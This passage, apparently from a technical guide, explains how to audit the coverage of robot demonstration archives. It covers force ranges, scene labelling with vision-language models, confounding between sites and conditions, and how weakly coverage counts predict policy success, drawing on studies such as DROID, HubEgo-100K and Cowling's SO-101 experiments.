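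Operators can fill the jamming row on purpose. For USB insertion, they might use the method of Tang and colleagues, whose operator misaligned the plug with the port and then demonstrated the correction. Between 20% and 30% of the group's demonstrations included some kind of recovery, or roughly 84 to 126 of the 420 on its main robot. In one run, the trained policy got stuck, lifted the plug, realigned it and pushed it in. That is encouraging, but the group never varied the share of recoveries, so 20–30% is a starting point rather than a tested minimum.

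### Why a force range is unlike a lighting range

The lamp above the fixture gives 500 lux whatever the arm does, so the team knows the light range of an episode before the arm moves. Force is partly a result of the arm's own movement. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues express this as:

force = Φ(position, speed, environment)

Φ is the unknown rule for how the surroundings push back, and it depends on properties such as stiffness and friction. In the simplest case, the part behaves like a spring, and the force is its stiffness times the distance the tool presses into it. If an operator presses a reinforced housing 3 mm past first contact at a stiffness of 10 N/mm, the archive records 30 N. If a new batch has a stiffness of 15 N/mm, the same 3 mm produces 45 N, which is above the declared range. If the housing lands on the rim of the fixture, where the stiffness is 40 N/mm, the same movement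 would produce 120 N unless something stops the arm.

A recorded force of 30 N shows that one operator reached it with one housing, but not that the policy will stop there. Many policies output only target positions, so they may repeat the movement without controlling the force. The ForceVLA2 policy also outputs a target force for the controller to track, but it still has to learn the right target from the recordings.

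The coverage table should therefore include the causes of force alongside the force itself. At the workstation, these are the batch of parts, oil on the surface, the misalignment at first contact and the speed of approach. Friction appears to matter a great deal. Tang and colleagues trained several policies to flip a wooden box upright, then gave them a 3D-printed box with different friction. All had force input:

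| Policy | Wooden box | 3D-printed box |
|---|---|---|
| ForceLDM | 95% | 80% |
| Seer with force | 95% | 73% |
| TA-VLA | 80% | 13% |
| ForceVLA | 65% | 0% |

The new box also looked different, so friction may not explain the whole drop. Even so, two policies that had handled one box fairly well nearly always failed on another, and nobody could have predicted this from a table with only a force column.

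### Recording how force responds

Successful demonstrations tend to stay close to the right force, so they contain little information about what happens at higher or lower forces. *ForceWAM* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pushing a box at roughly 10 N. A recording of that push may not show how the force changes if the robot presses farther or backs away.

They tested a remedy they call play, in which operators press, slide and release without trying to complete the task. For each of three families of tasks, they collected 200 successful demonstrations and 200 play episodes. In their system, a world model trained only on the demonstrations predicts the images and wrist forces that should come next if the task goes well. An inverse dynamics model trained on both the demonstrations and the play episodes computes which action would produce that future, and adjusts the action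 as new force readings arrive.

Adding play to the training of the inverse dynamics model raised success in every test, with 20 trials per condition:

| Task | Demonstrations only | With play |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding along a scale at 5–15 N | 40% | 85% |
| Flipping a box | 75% | 95% |
| Flipping a box while someone disturbs it | 65% | 85% |
| Placing a ring on a pole | 75% | 90% |

The gain was largest in sliding, where the robot has to hold the force within a band along the whole path. But the version with play also had twice as many episodes, so some of the gain may come from having more data. The group did not test 200 extra demonstrations in place of the play.

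Play had the opposite effect on two policies that learn actions directly from all their recordings. Both got worse on all four tests, and one of them, ImplicitRDP, fell from 55% to 30% at placing the ring. Xu and colleagues suggest that these policies copied play actions that did nothing to advance the task. Whether a play recording fills a cell in the audit therefore depends on how the team trains. A team that uses ordinary behaviour cloning should list play in its own column and leave it out of the coverage score. This does not apply to the deliberate jams described above, because the operator goes on to finish the insertion.

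### Do force recordings improve the policy?

Three of the research groups compared policies with and without force input on physical robots. The figures are average success rates:

| Study | No force input | Force added as a plain input | Model designed to use force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, five tasks | 18% | 17% | 66% |
| Tang and colleagues, wrist sensor, five tasks | 41.1% | 58.5% | 87.1% |
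| Tang and colleagues, motor currents, two tasks | 20% | 17.5% | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues, six tasks | 22% | Not reported | 83% |

The gains in the last column are large and appear on different robots and tasks. In the middle column, simply adding the force signal helped in only one of three cases. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues cite earlier findings that a plain force input can disturb what a model has already learned. A full set of force cells therefore helps little if the policy doesn't use the signal, and even less if it has no force input.

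The last column also includes changes other than force. ForceLDM learns to predict both force and movement in the camera image. It averaged 90.7% on three tasks with both, and 68% with force alone. ForceVLA2 also receives text prompts for each step of the task. These experiments support recording force for contact tasks, but none of them varied the range of forces or the number of jams in the training data, so they can't be used to decide how many episodes each contact regime needs.

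### Forces from people and from remote control

Recorded forces also depend on what the operator could feel. In teleoperation with force feedback, the hand controls push back when the robot meets resistance. Lee and colleagues point out that operators find it hard to apply accurate forces without this feedback, and that recording with GELLO, a teleoperation system that lacked it in their setup, took them far longer than with their handheld gripper. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues used a version of GELLO with force feedback, so the archive should state whether feedback was on, not just which equipment was used.

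Operators who cannot feel the part may press harder than necessary, and a cloned policy would learn to do the same. The team can check for this by measuring some insertions done by hand. If people seat a standard housing by hand with 12 N but the remote operators typically used 22 N, many episodes fall in the 15–25 N range because of the remote controls, not because the part needs that much force.

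Handheld grippers avoid that problem because the person feels the contact directly. Lee and colleagues mounted the same model of sensor on their gripper and their robot, and corrected both for tool weight in the same way, so readings in newtons are comparable. But a person's arm yields differently from a robot's when a part sticks. They ran the robot with a compliance controller, which lets the arm yield under load. A stiffer arm following the same path could produce higher forces.

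Sensor gloves can supply many more examples than a robot, but weaker evidence about force. Li, Zhao and colleagues recorded 1,000 demonstrations per task from people wearing gloves with pressure sensors, and 150 from a robot hand. Policies trained on both succeeded in 70% of trials, compared with 29% for the strongest rival method, so human recordings can help with training. But the group scaled the human and robot touch readings separately, each by its own lowest and highest values, so a reading of 0.5 from the glove may not be the same pressure as 0.5 from the robot. The workstation team could use such recordings as examples of sliding or sticking, but not to show that the archive covers a range of forces in newtons. Videos of hands without touch sensors can't reliably show even which contact regimes the archive covers.

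The coverage table should keep simulated forces in its simulation column. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues tested on real robots because errors in modelling friction and contact make simulated results less reliable for tasks like theirs.

### Forces for the task and limits for people

The force ranges so far, like the 25 N limit for thin housings, all concern the task or the part. The 5–15 N band in ForceWAM defines successful sliding. Tang and colleagues call 25 N a safety threshold and counted a trial as a failure if the contact force reached it, but they applied it to plugs, gears, boxes and a whiteboard. Their threshold matches the limit for thin housings only by coincidence, and neither figure indicates what force is safe against a person.

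A force limit that protects people depends on which part of the body is touched, whether it can move away, and the contact area. A force of 30 N produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² through a flat 3 cm² pad, but 300 N/cm² through the corner of a housing with an area of 0.1 cm². The robot's wrist sensor would record 30 N in both cases, and it would record nothing if the robot's elbow trapped someone against the bench.

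The two kinds of limit can also conflict. Filling the 25–40 N cells teaches the policy to press hard, which the reinforced housings require, but the same force could injure a hand in the fixture. The team therefore has to base the limit for people on an assessment of possible injuries and enforce it independently of the policy. Nobody should record demonstrations of a robot striking a person, so the declaration should list this limit as a restriction on the machine, not a range for operators to fill.

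## Which objects, places and lighting has the archive recorded?

Robot arms log their joint angles automatically, but an episode file usually has no channel for oil on a housing, a shadow across the fixture or a person standing beside the bench. Somebody has to label these conditions before the team can count them, and some of the labels will be wrong.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to collect are notes that operators make while recording. An operator knows which bin a part came from and whether anyone wiped it, even if the cameras can't show either. But people fill in forms carelessly. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a robot model and its training data, gives "lerobot_test" and "Test run" as examples of task labels in crowd-sourced recordings. Free-text notes about the surroundings would probably be no better, so the recording software should offer a fixed list of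 choices and should not start recording until the operator picks one.

Instruments provide readings that two engineers can agree on. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, give the example of a camera on a train. They measure ambient light with a light meter, calculate the sun's position from astronomical tables, and work out the type of surroundings from the train's position on a map. At the workstation, reading a light meter and thermometer and calibrating the camera at the start of each session would take a few minutes. If nobody measures the light during a session, the team cannot recover the reading later, though the building's records might still supply the temperature.

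For an existing archive, the team often has only the video. People can watch it and add labels, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, can do so much faster. Neither can label something that the images don't show:

| Property | What images alone can establish | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Object identity | Usually the type, if the types look different | Part number |
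| Material | Appearance, but not weight, stiffness or friction | Material from the parts list |
| Background | Whatever was in view | Site and station number |
| Clutter | Most of it, except hidden objects | A counting rule, such as objects within 30 cm of the fixture |
| Lighting | Shadows and glare, but not lux, because many cameras adjust their exposure | Light meter reading |
| Camera placement | That a camera has moved, but not reliably how far | Calibration for each session |
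| Surface condition | Heavy dirt, but perhaps not a thin film of oil | Operator's label |
| People nearby | That someone was in view, but not that nobody was near | Presence sensor or operator's note |

The last row matters for safety. The DROID archive's recording rules aim to keep the operator out of the camera's view, so a room that looks empty may have had a person in it. A team that declares "nobody within reach" as a condition cannot confirm from such images that its recordings meet it.

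### How often automatic labels are wrong

Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of object recognition, in *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*. They photographed 151 tabletop scenes containing 26 kinds of object and gave six vision-language models one image of each scene and a list of permitted names. The models named between 60.3% and 95.9% of the objects present.

The models were much worse at judging an object's distance from the camera, with median errors ranging from 97 to 414 mm. When Saccon and colleagues instead took the distance from a depth sensor and used a separate program to outline each object, the median error fell to about 12 mm. That error still spans more than two of the workstation's 5 mm position ranges, so the team needs its own calibrated measurement of part position.

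For actions, *Physical Words* (2026) reports that labels from a GPT model agreed with human labels on 95% of 500 examples. The errors mostly involved ambiguous or incidental movements, such as fingers tapping the table during a pause, which the model could label as a click. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers judged 457 automatic labels for the robot's arms. All three called 56.7% of the labels fair and 4.4% unfair, but they disagreed about the other 38.9%. The error rate for those labels could therefore be from 4.4% to 43.3%, depending on how strictly one judges them.

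None of these rates applies to oil, lighting or people nearby. The closest evidence on lighting is a test in *SkillWrapper* (2025), a robot-planning method that uses a vision-language model to judge the state of a scene. The model worked under most lighting but not in heavy shadows, and the test used only five arrangements per lighting condition. If that result holds more widely, labels will be least reliable in the dim cells, where the workstation already has gaps.

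### How a 5% error fills an empty cell

Suppose the workstation's operators left the surface field blank, and the team has a model label every housing as dry or oily, with 5% of the labels wrong. One cell contains 40 episodes with standard housings, all dry, in the dimmest light. The matching oily cell is empty. On average, the model will label two of the 40 as oily. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one such label is:

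1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

If one episode is enough to count a cell as covered, the empty oily cell will probably appear covered. Requiring at least ten episodes would prevent that here, but not in a larger archive. For example, if the dry cell had 400 episodes, the oily cell would appear to have about 20.

Labeling errors distort the counts of rare conditions most. If 100 of an archive's 10,000 episodes are oily and the model labels 95% of both oily and dry episodes correctly, it would label 95 oily episodes and 495 dry ones as oily. The table would then show 590 oily episodes, 84% of which would be dry.

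A person can feasibly watch those 590 episodes and correct the labels. About five oily episodes would still be labelled dry, but missing them only makes coverage look lower than it is. *SSC* (2026) describes a more thorough way to build reference labels, in which several models vote and a human reviewer then checks every result against the video. That would be slow for a whole archive but suits the critical cells.

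An overall accuracy figure can also hide the false detections that make an empty cell look filled. Saccon and colleagues measured the share of real objects that each model named, which does not penalise a model for naming objects that are absent.

Checking more labels also gives a more precise estimate of their error rate. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), reviewers agreed with 48 of 50 simulator-generated object labels. With only 50 checks, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. The 500 examples in *Physical Words* narrow the range to about 3% to 7%. But a random sample of 500 episodes from the 10,000-episode archive would include only about five with oily parts, so the team should sample from each label separately.

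Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts check a sample, that annotators receive the data in random order, and that each label be traceable to the person who made it. They also want a special check on long runs of the same label, because an annotator who has just confirmed 200 dry housings may miss an oily one.

### What DROID documents about its scenes

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that its archive covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings. It counts a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changes substantially, for example when the robot moves to another corner of a kitchen. A new tablecloth or a different arrangement of objects does not count. The paper lists 311 scenes for Open X-Embodiment, 24 for BridgeData V2 and seven for RH20T. The strict definition makes DROID's total more credible, but it also means that a team cannot tell from the scene count how many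 table surfaces the archive contains.

The DROID team used a vision-language model to sort the scenes into ten types, such as offices and homes. The paper's main text describes the labels as high-quality but gives no error rate. The record of camera placement is stronger, because collectors calibrated the external cameras with a printed checkerboard in each new scene. DROID contains 1,417 camera viewpoints.

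DROID's collection software occasionally gave operators random prompts to change the lighting, move the cameras, nudge the robot's base, or add and remove objects. This is a good way to get variety within a scene, but the prompts don't measure light levels, and the robot platform that Khazatsky and colleagues describe has no light meter. A team therefore could not sort DROID's episodes into the workstation's four lux ranges with any confidence.

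Episodes are spread somewhat unevenly across scenes. The 20 scenes with the most episodes contain 7,362 of the 76,000 successful ones, an average of 368 each, compared with about 135 across all scenes. A team that needs kitchens should count both the kitchens and the episodes in each, because a few kitchens could account for much of the total.

### HubEgo-100K as a worked audit

*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) audited 10,124 hours of video that people recorded with head-mounted phones while doing their own work. The video contains no robot actions, so it cannot fill motion or force cells, but a robot team could audit surroundings the same way.

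For each property, the group counted the distinct values and then calculated an effective number, which allows for uneven use:

effective number = e^H, where H = −sum of p × ln(p)

Here p is each value's share of the hours. If two sites each have half the hours, the effective number is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 1.4.

| Property | How the group measured it | Distinct values | Effective number |
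|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Identifier for each person | 12,227 | 5,666 |
| Environments | Each pairing of a person with a type of setting | 15,548 | 7,244 |
| Setting types | Vision-language model | 11 | 7.7 |
| Task types | Task the person was asked to record | 56 | 31.0 |
| Action families | Vision-language model | 35 | 20.8 |
| Phone models | Phone's own record | 56 | 15.8 |

The recordings are spread across many people, and nobody contributed more than 0.22% of the hours. They are more concentrated by task. Two of the 56 task types, building-site work and garment or shoe workshops, account for 23% of the hours, while feeding pets has 0.8 hours from 14 people.

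A table of hours also doesn't show how many places each task was recorded in. Cleaning crews recorded 321 hours in 897 environments, while pet groomers recorded 318 hours in only 281.

Combining properties reveals more gaps. The 35 action families and 30 categories of work form 1,050 combinations. The archive has some data for 663 of them (63%) and at least an hour for 331 (32%). Some of the combinations without data probably occur rarely, and the group did not specify which combinations the archive should contain.

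The environment count needs more caution because Amirian and colleagues removed location data for privacy and counted each pairing of a person and a type of place as one environment. Two people who share a workshop therefore count as two environments, and one person's two workshops count as one. The 3,321 environments beyond the first for each person also depend on the model's labels. If the model labels someone's garage a workshop in one video and a vehicle-repair site in another, the garage counts twice. Amirian and colleagues call the count a close stand-in for the number of sites, but say that no human reviewers have audited the annotations.

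The tables that describe each episode have no field for light level, surface condition or temperature, all of which appear in a typical robot declaration. They include the time of day, with 49.0% of hours in the afternoon and 7.3% at night, but this doesn't establish the light level, because a bench under a strong lamp at night can be brighter than a garage at noon.

Filtering also affected the results. At least one hand appears in 94.7% of the sampled frames, but the group had already dropped recordings in which hands were mostly out of view. It also removed footage in which review models detected other people's faces, so a low count of bystanders in the released video would be weak evidence of how often other people were present.

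### When two conditions always occur together

The HubEgo-100K audit includes a measurement that can help find confounding, where two conditions vary together so that their effects cannot be separated. The effective number of action families is 20.8 across the whole dataset but averages 5.8 within a single category of work, so knowing the category greatly narrows down the likely actions. That is natural for trades, but a similar link between a site and a surface condition would be a problem.

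Suppose the workstation's 600 episodes break down like this:

| Site, day and robot | Dry | Oily |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, Monday, robot 1 | 230 | 0 |
| Site A, Wednesday, robot 1 | 220 | 0 |
| Site B, Thursday, robot 2 | 0 | 150 |

All 150 oily episodes were recorded at site B, on one day, with one robot, so a count by surface overstates how well the archive covers oily parts. If site B has a blue bench and its operator pressed more slowly, the policy could learn to press slowly whenever a blue bench is in view. It might then treat an oily part at site A as dry.

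Cappi and colleagues illustrate the same problem with pictures of cats and dogs, where every cat is indoors beside a food bowl and every dog is outside on a green background. A model can separate the pictures without learning anything about the animals. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts in robot policies to archives that pool datasets with little variety within each one and large differences between them. Adding another narrow dataset can therefore raise the coverage score while giving the policy one more misleading cue.

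Before anyone trains a policy, the team splits the counts by site, day, robot and operator and checks whether each condition still appears after removing any one group. Without site B, all 150 oily episodes disappear, so the archive has no evidence about oil from any other site.

The usual random split into training and test data would hide this. Both sets would contain oily parts on the blue bench, so a policy that relied on the bench could score well. Amirian and colleagues recommend keeping all of one contributor's recordings in the same set. This is a large improvement, but two contributors who share a workplace could still be placed in different sets. A robot team knows its own sites, so it can split the data by site.

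The team needs some dry parts at site B and some oily ones at site A, preferably recorded on other days and with the robots swapped, because more oily episodes from site B would not solve the problem. Even 20 of each would break the link between oily parts and site B, although a policy might need more to learn from them. DROID followed the same principle during collection by using random prompts to change lighting and clutter regardless of the next task.

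### Why frames and repeats are weak evidence

A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 2,700 during a 90-second episode. They usually show the same bench under the same lamp, so they count as one observation for most questions about surroundings. Cappi and colleagues warn that neighbouring frames are so similar that splitting them between the training and test sets biases the result.

Multiple cameras can inflate a count in the same way. RH20T's published total of 110,000 sequences includes each camera's video as a separate sequence. Khazatsky and colleagues counted each robot movement once and found about 13,000. The extra views help cover different camera placements, but they add no new objects or rooms.

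Several episodes can also come from the same recording. HubEgo-100K's 72,754 episodes come from 41,688 continuous recordings, because the group cut out unsuitable stretches and divided segments longer than 30 minutes. Its tables identify each episode's source recording, so users can regroup the pieces. Without such identifiers, users can't easily distinguish one long session from several short ones.

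If the background never changes during a session, the correlation ρ in the earlier formula for repeated trials is 1, and the effective number of observations is the number of sessions. Object position may change in every episode, so it can have many more effective observations. The team should therefore choose what to count for each property: episodes for part position, calibrations for camera placement, and sites for background. The workstation's 150 oily episodes count as only one observation of background.

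## How well does coverage predict what the policy will do?

In experiments, varied recordings raise a policy's success rate on average. But policies trained on the same archive can behave very differently, and the number of recordings of a condition is a poor guide to whether a particular policy will fail in it.

### More places or more recordings

The usual rule of thumb comes from a 2025 study of data scaling by Lin and colleagues. As Amirian and colleagues summarise it, generalisation follows a power law in the number of training environments and objects, while extra demonstrations in the same environment eventually stop helping. In a power law, each doubling has the same proportional effect, so if going from four workshops to eight cut the failure rate in a new workshop from 40% to 30%, going from eight to 16 would cut it to 22.5%.

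This further supports counting sites when measuring background coverage. Another 150 oily housing episodes from site B would probably help less than ten from each of 15 new sites. But the law describes average success in unfamiliar places, so it can't be used to predict whether the policy will cope with an oily part in dim light.

### One task with every position measured

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested the link between coverage and policy behavior on one task with the SO-101, a low-cost arm. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling recorded 225 demonstrations, set 25 aside, and trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest. Each policy attempted the same ten ball placements, with 30 seconds per attempt, for a total of 1,340 scored runs.

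ACT and Diffusion Policy learned to control the arm from these recordings alone. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions, and their developers had already trained them on recordings from other robots. The main results were:

| Policy | 12 episodes | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
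| π0.5, whole action module retrained | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| π0.5, small adapter trained | 1 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 25 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Diffusion Policy, original recordings | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 20 |

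A second paper, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), used the front camera to locate the balls in every recording. With 12 training episodes, the median distance from a held-out green ball to the nearest training ball was 19 mm. It fell to 12 mm with 50 episodes and 5 mm with 200.

ACT succeeded far more often when the ball positions were closer together. The better version of π0.5 achieved nearly all of its gain by 25 episodes. A coverage score for ball positions would be the same for every policy in a column of the table, but the policies' success rates with 200 episodes ranged from 0% to 88%.

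Cowling trained each kind of policy for a fixed number of steps, which complicates the comparison. Training on 200 episodes used each frame about 17 times less often than training on 12. The second paper suggests that this mattered mainly for Diffusion Policy. ACT and SmolVLA had stopped improving on held-out recordings well before training ended.

Distance was slightly better at showing which placements would be hard. Across all the policies, the two placements with the lowest success, 22% and 25%, were 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest ball in the 12-episode set. The easiest, at 45%, was 9 mm away. With 12 episodes, the rank correlation between distance and success was −0.53 (−1 would mean that success fell with every increase in distance). With 200 episodes, every placement had a training ball within 11 mm, and the correlation was +0.15.

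Even the relation at small sample sizes is uncertain. Averaged over the five dataset sizes, the correlation was only −0.26, which chance could explain (p = 0.08). In the hardest placement, the ball was also partly outside the camera's view. A large distance from the nearest recording is therefore a useful warning, but small differences in distance do little to predict which placement will fail.

Testing the policy in every cell would measure its performance directly, but it takes many trials because scores vary between repeated tests. When Cowling tested the same saved policy twice on the ten placements, the two scores differed by two successes on average. Testing the policy ten times in each of the workstation's 256 cells would take 2,560 runs, and a cell with five successes could still have a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 76%.

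### How precision affects the amount of data

The ball measurements also show how quickly the number of recordings needed grows as the spacing gets finer. Position on a table has two dimensions, so halving the spacing takes about four times as many recordings. Going from 12 recordings to 200, nearly a 17-fold increase, should divide the spacing by about four, which is close to the measured fall from 19 mm to 5 mm. At the same rate, a spacing of 2.5 mm would take about 800 recordings and 1 mm about 5,000. If the part could also be rotated, halving the spacing in all three dimensions would take eight times as many.

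A policy can generalise between recorded points, so it doesn't need a recording at every one. The coverage it needs depends partly on how exact the movement has to be. Cowling checked the recording of each run to see how far the arm got. Trained on 12 episodes, ACT closed its gripper away from the ball in 47 of 60 runs. With 25 or 50 episodes, it usually reached the ball but lost its grip in 14 and 15 runs respectively. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 runs and delivered nearly every ball it picked up.

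This policy needed fewer recorded episodes to learn to aim the gripper roughly than to learn to hold the ball reliably. The median miss on the first grasp fell from 74 pixels with 12 episodes to 18 pixels with 100, in a wrist-camera image 320 pixels wide.

Adding more positions did not solve the same problem for π0.5. With 25 or more episodes, it reached the ball in 37 or 38 of 40 runs at each dataset size but carried it in only 28 to 31. The positions were already spaced closely enough for it to reach the ball, so the remaining problem was probably in the grasp.

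A housing that must fit a rigid fixture needs finer alignment than a felt ball landing in a basket. The workstation team should therefore expect to record more variation for the align and press phases than for the approach. Neither of Cowling's papers shows how to convert a tolerance in millimetres into a number of episodes.

### Well-covered states can still produce failures

In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 282 of the 1,340 runs and had little to do with where the ball was. Every demonstration starts in the rest pose, so by episode count it would be the best-covered state in the archive. But the operator also holds still at the start of the recordings, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to do the same. It failed to start in 106 of 110 runs.

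After Cowling removed the idle stretch, policies trained by the same method failed to start in only 15 of 150 runs. Adding more of the original recordings would have raised the count for the rest pose but repeated the unhelpful idle stretch. Idle time is only part of the explanation, since ACT and π0.5 learned from the same untrimmed recordings and always started, and two retrained versions of Diffusion Policy started in 12 of 20 runs.

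Cowling recorded the demonstrations at about 500 lux but ran most tests at 117 to 394 lux, so much of the testing was in light the demonstrations didn't cover. Brightening the light to match the recordings raised the successes of five Diffusion Policy models, all trained on the original recordings, from two to eight out of 50. With the same change, five SmolVLA models went from 15 successes to ten, a difference small enough to be chance.

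Teams often use error on held-out recordings to forecast a policy's success without running robot trials. Cowling compared this error with the results of 930 runs of 82 saved policies. Within each kind of policy, lower error correlated with higher success, but the number of training episodes correlated with success at least as strongly. Among policies trained on the same episodes, error no longer correlated with success.

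Error on held-out demonstrations predicted success even less well across different kinds of policy. With 200 training episodes, the kinds with lower error tended to succeed less often, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in just 3 of 110 runs across all dataset sizes. This is partly because the error covers a different length of movement for each kind of policy. The held-out demonstrations also include no cases where the arm never starts, because the operator always moved eventually. When Cowling left out the runs in which SmolVLA never started, SmolVLA's error predicted its success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

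The earlier β-Data and force-sensing experiments also found large differences in success that a simple count of objects, places or sensor readings would miss.

### Longer training can make sparse conditions worse

Even with a fixed archive and a fixed kind of policy, the length of training can change where failures occur. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, studied this in simulation. They saved policies at intervals during training and ran each one repeatedly from the same starting arrangements. For k attempts at each start, they calculate:

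pass@k = average over all starts of 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that one attempt from a given start succeeds. When k is 1, the result is the ordinary success rate. As k grows, it approaches the share of starts from which the policy can succeed at all. Sun and colleagues call this share coverage, although it describes the policy rather than the archive.

Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of success from each of two starts. Its average success is 50%, and pass@8 is 99.6%. If further training changes those chances to 95% and 5%, the average is still 50%, but pass@8 falls to 67%.

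Sun and colleagues found a similar split in policies trained on 200 demonstrations of a single task and in a model trained on 65 tasks with 100 demonstrations each. As training continued, average success rose or levelled off while pass@k for large k fell. The policies became more reliable from easy starts but less reliable from hard ones. Later versions fitted the training data more closely, and their error on held-out recordings rose most in situations with few similar training examples.

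A new version of the workstation policy, trained on the same 600 episodes, could therefore do better on average but worse in the sparse cells, and the coverage table would be identical for both versions. The evidence for this comes from simulations that can restore exactly the same starting conditions, which is difficult on a real robot, but it is a good reason to report performance in sparse cells separately whenever the training changes.

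### Which missing conditions do most harm?

Some gaps matter much more than others, and which ones matter most depends on the policy. In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained ACT and π0.5 on 100 simulated demonstrations of each of 28 tasks. The demonstrations included none of the changes they planned to test. They then applied 19 kinds of change, including new colours, lighting, camera positions, object sizes and instructions, and ran 200 episodes for each change to a task.

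| Change | ACT, one arm / two arms | π0.5, one arm / two arms |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance, average of all visual changes | −28.6% / −29.1% | −7.7% / −9.9% |
| Reworded instruction with the same meaning | −0.3% / −0.6% | −19.2% / −24.0% |
| Different starting poses | −21.8% / −40.9% | −12.9% / −51.4% |

These are average changes in success. The paper mixes relative decreases with decreases in percentage points, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the differences between the two policies are large enough to be informative. An archive with only one table colour would have a serious gap for ACT and a smaller one for π0.5. Rewording the instruction affected π0.5 more than ACT. Morgan and colleagues suspect that ACT ignored the instructions, which would make it robust to rewording but unable to use them to choose between tasks.

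Different starting poses were hard for both policies, especially with two arms. Changing the object's size had little effect or even helped, since a larger banana is easier to scoop. So cell weights based only on a condition's frequency and danger leave out how badly this particular policy performs without examples of that condition.

The experiment measures how much leaving a condition out of the archive reduces performance, but not how many recordings would fill the gap. Better performance under familiar conditions also didn't mean better generalisation. Without any changes, ACT had the higher average success rate, at 29.2% with one arm and 44.5% with two, compared with 21.2% and 12.6% for π0.5.

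To check the simulation, Morgan and colleagues trained an ACT policy on real recordings of five tasks and ran 700 physical trials under seven conditions. Differences in simulated success accounted for only about half the variation in real success (R² = 0.49). When they expressed each result as a share of success under normal conditions, the simulated and real figures differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. The simulator is therefore better for ranking visual changes than for estimating a failure rate. It is weakest for the workstation's hardest conditions because it doesn't fully capture the effects of friction and force.

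The choice of training tasks also matters. *RoboGene* (2026) describes physical tests of policies pretrained on different lists of tasks, then fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations of each of five new tasks. Each policy had 1,500 trials with new objects, backgrounds, distracting items, lighting or instructions. The average success rate was 19.0% with a task list written by people, 17.8% with one from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.8% with one from GPT-4o.

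The differences between tasks are much larger than the differences between these averages. Success rates were 30% to 46% for grilling skewers and 2% to 7% for building with blocks. Good results on one task in new lighting are therefore weak evidence that the policy will do well on another task in the same lighting.

### A coverage score tested against errors

Braat and colleagues directly tested whether a coverage score can predict errors in automated driving, using their competence score, the capped count adjusted for complexity. They trained a route planner on driving data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. They matched scenes by combinations of nine patterns, such as a vehicle ahead or a roundabout, and compared each Boston scene's score with how far the planner's route was from the one the vehicle took.

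The correlations between the competence score and four measures of error ranged from −0.087 to −0.103. Errors tended to fall as competence rose, as expected, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But a correlation of −0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error, and the share of routes that ended more than two metres from the right place was higher for middle scores than for the lowest ones.

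Braat and colleagues offer two plausible reasons. An unfamiliar scene can be easy, as when the car only has to wait behind a stationary vehicle, and their nine patterns may omit things that affect the planner. Both reasons would apply to a robot. An oily housing in its nominal position could be easy to handle even if its coverage cell contains no training data, while a worn finger pad could cause failures in a cell with plenty of data.

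The paper concludes that the score is valuable for predicting whether the planner's output is trustworthy, but the relation is too weak to support that. A robot team could use a similar score to decide what to record next, but shouldn't treat it as an estimate of the failure rate.

### Can broad pretraining replace the table?

A team might reasonably ask whether it needs a count if the count predicts so little. Nobody can record every home or towel a household robot will encounter, and a model trained on enough varied data may handle new combinations without examples of each. Figure's *Introducing Index*, which describes the robot company's collection of videos of people at work, makes this argument under the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem".

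Figure's own results support this view. The company says that humanoids running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a version trained without the human-behaviour data (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Figure says it kept the task-specific data and other training conditions the same.

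This result comes from a company, but the comparison is sensible, and a gain from 9% to 56% would be hard to achieve by filling cells one at a time. Independent tests support part of the argument. With 12 episodes, the better version of π0.5 succeeded in 16 of Cowling's 40 runs, and ACT succeeded in one. In *Colosseum V2*, π0.5 also performed much better under changes in appearance.

But breadth alone doesn't seem to be enough. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, says its later π0.7 model can combine skills in new ways because it was trained on data from many robots, people and earlier policies. It also says that simply merging these sources gave poor results, and that the training prompts had to describe how the robot should do each task as well as what to do.

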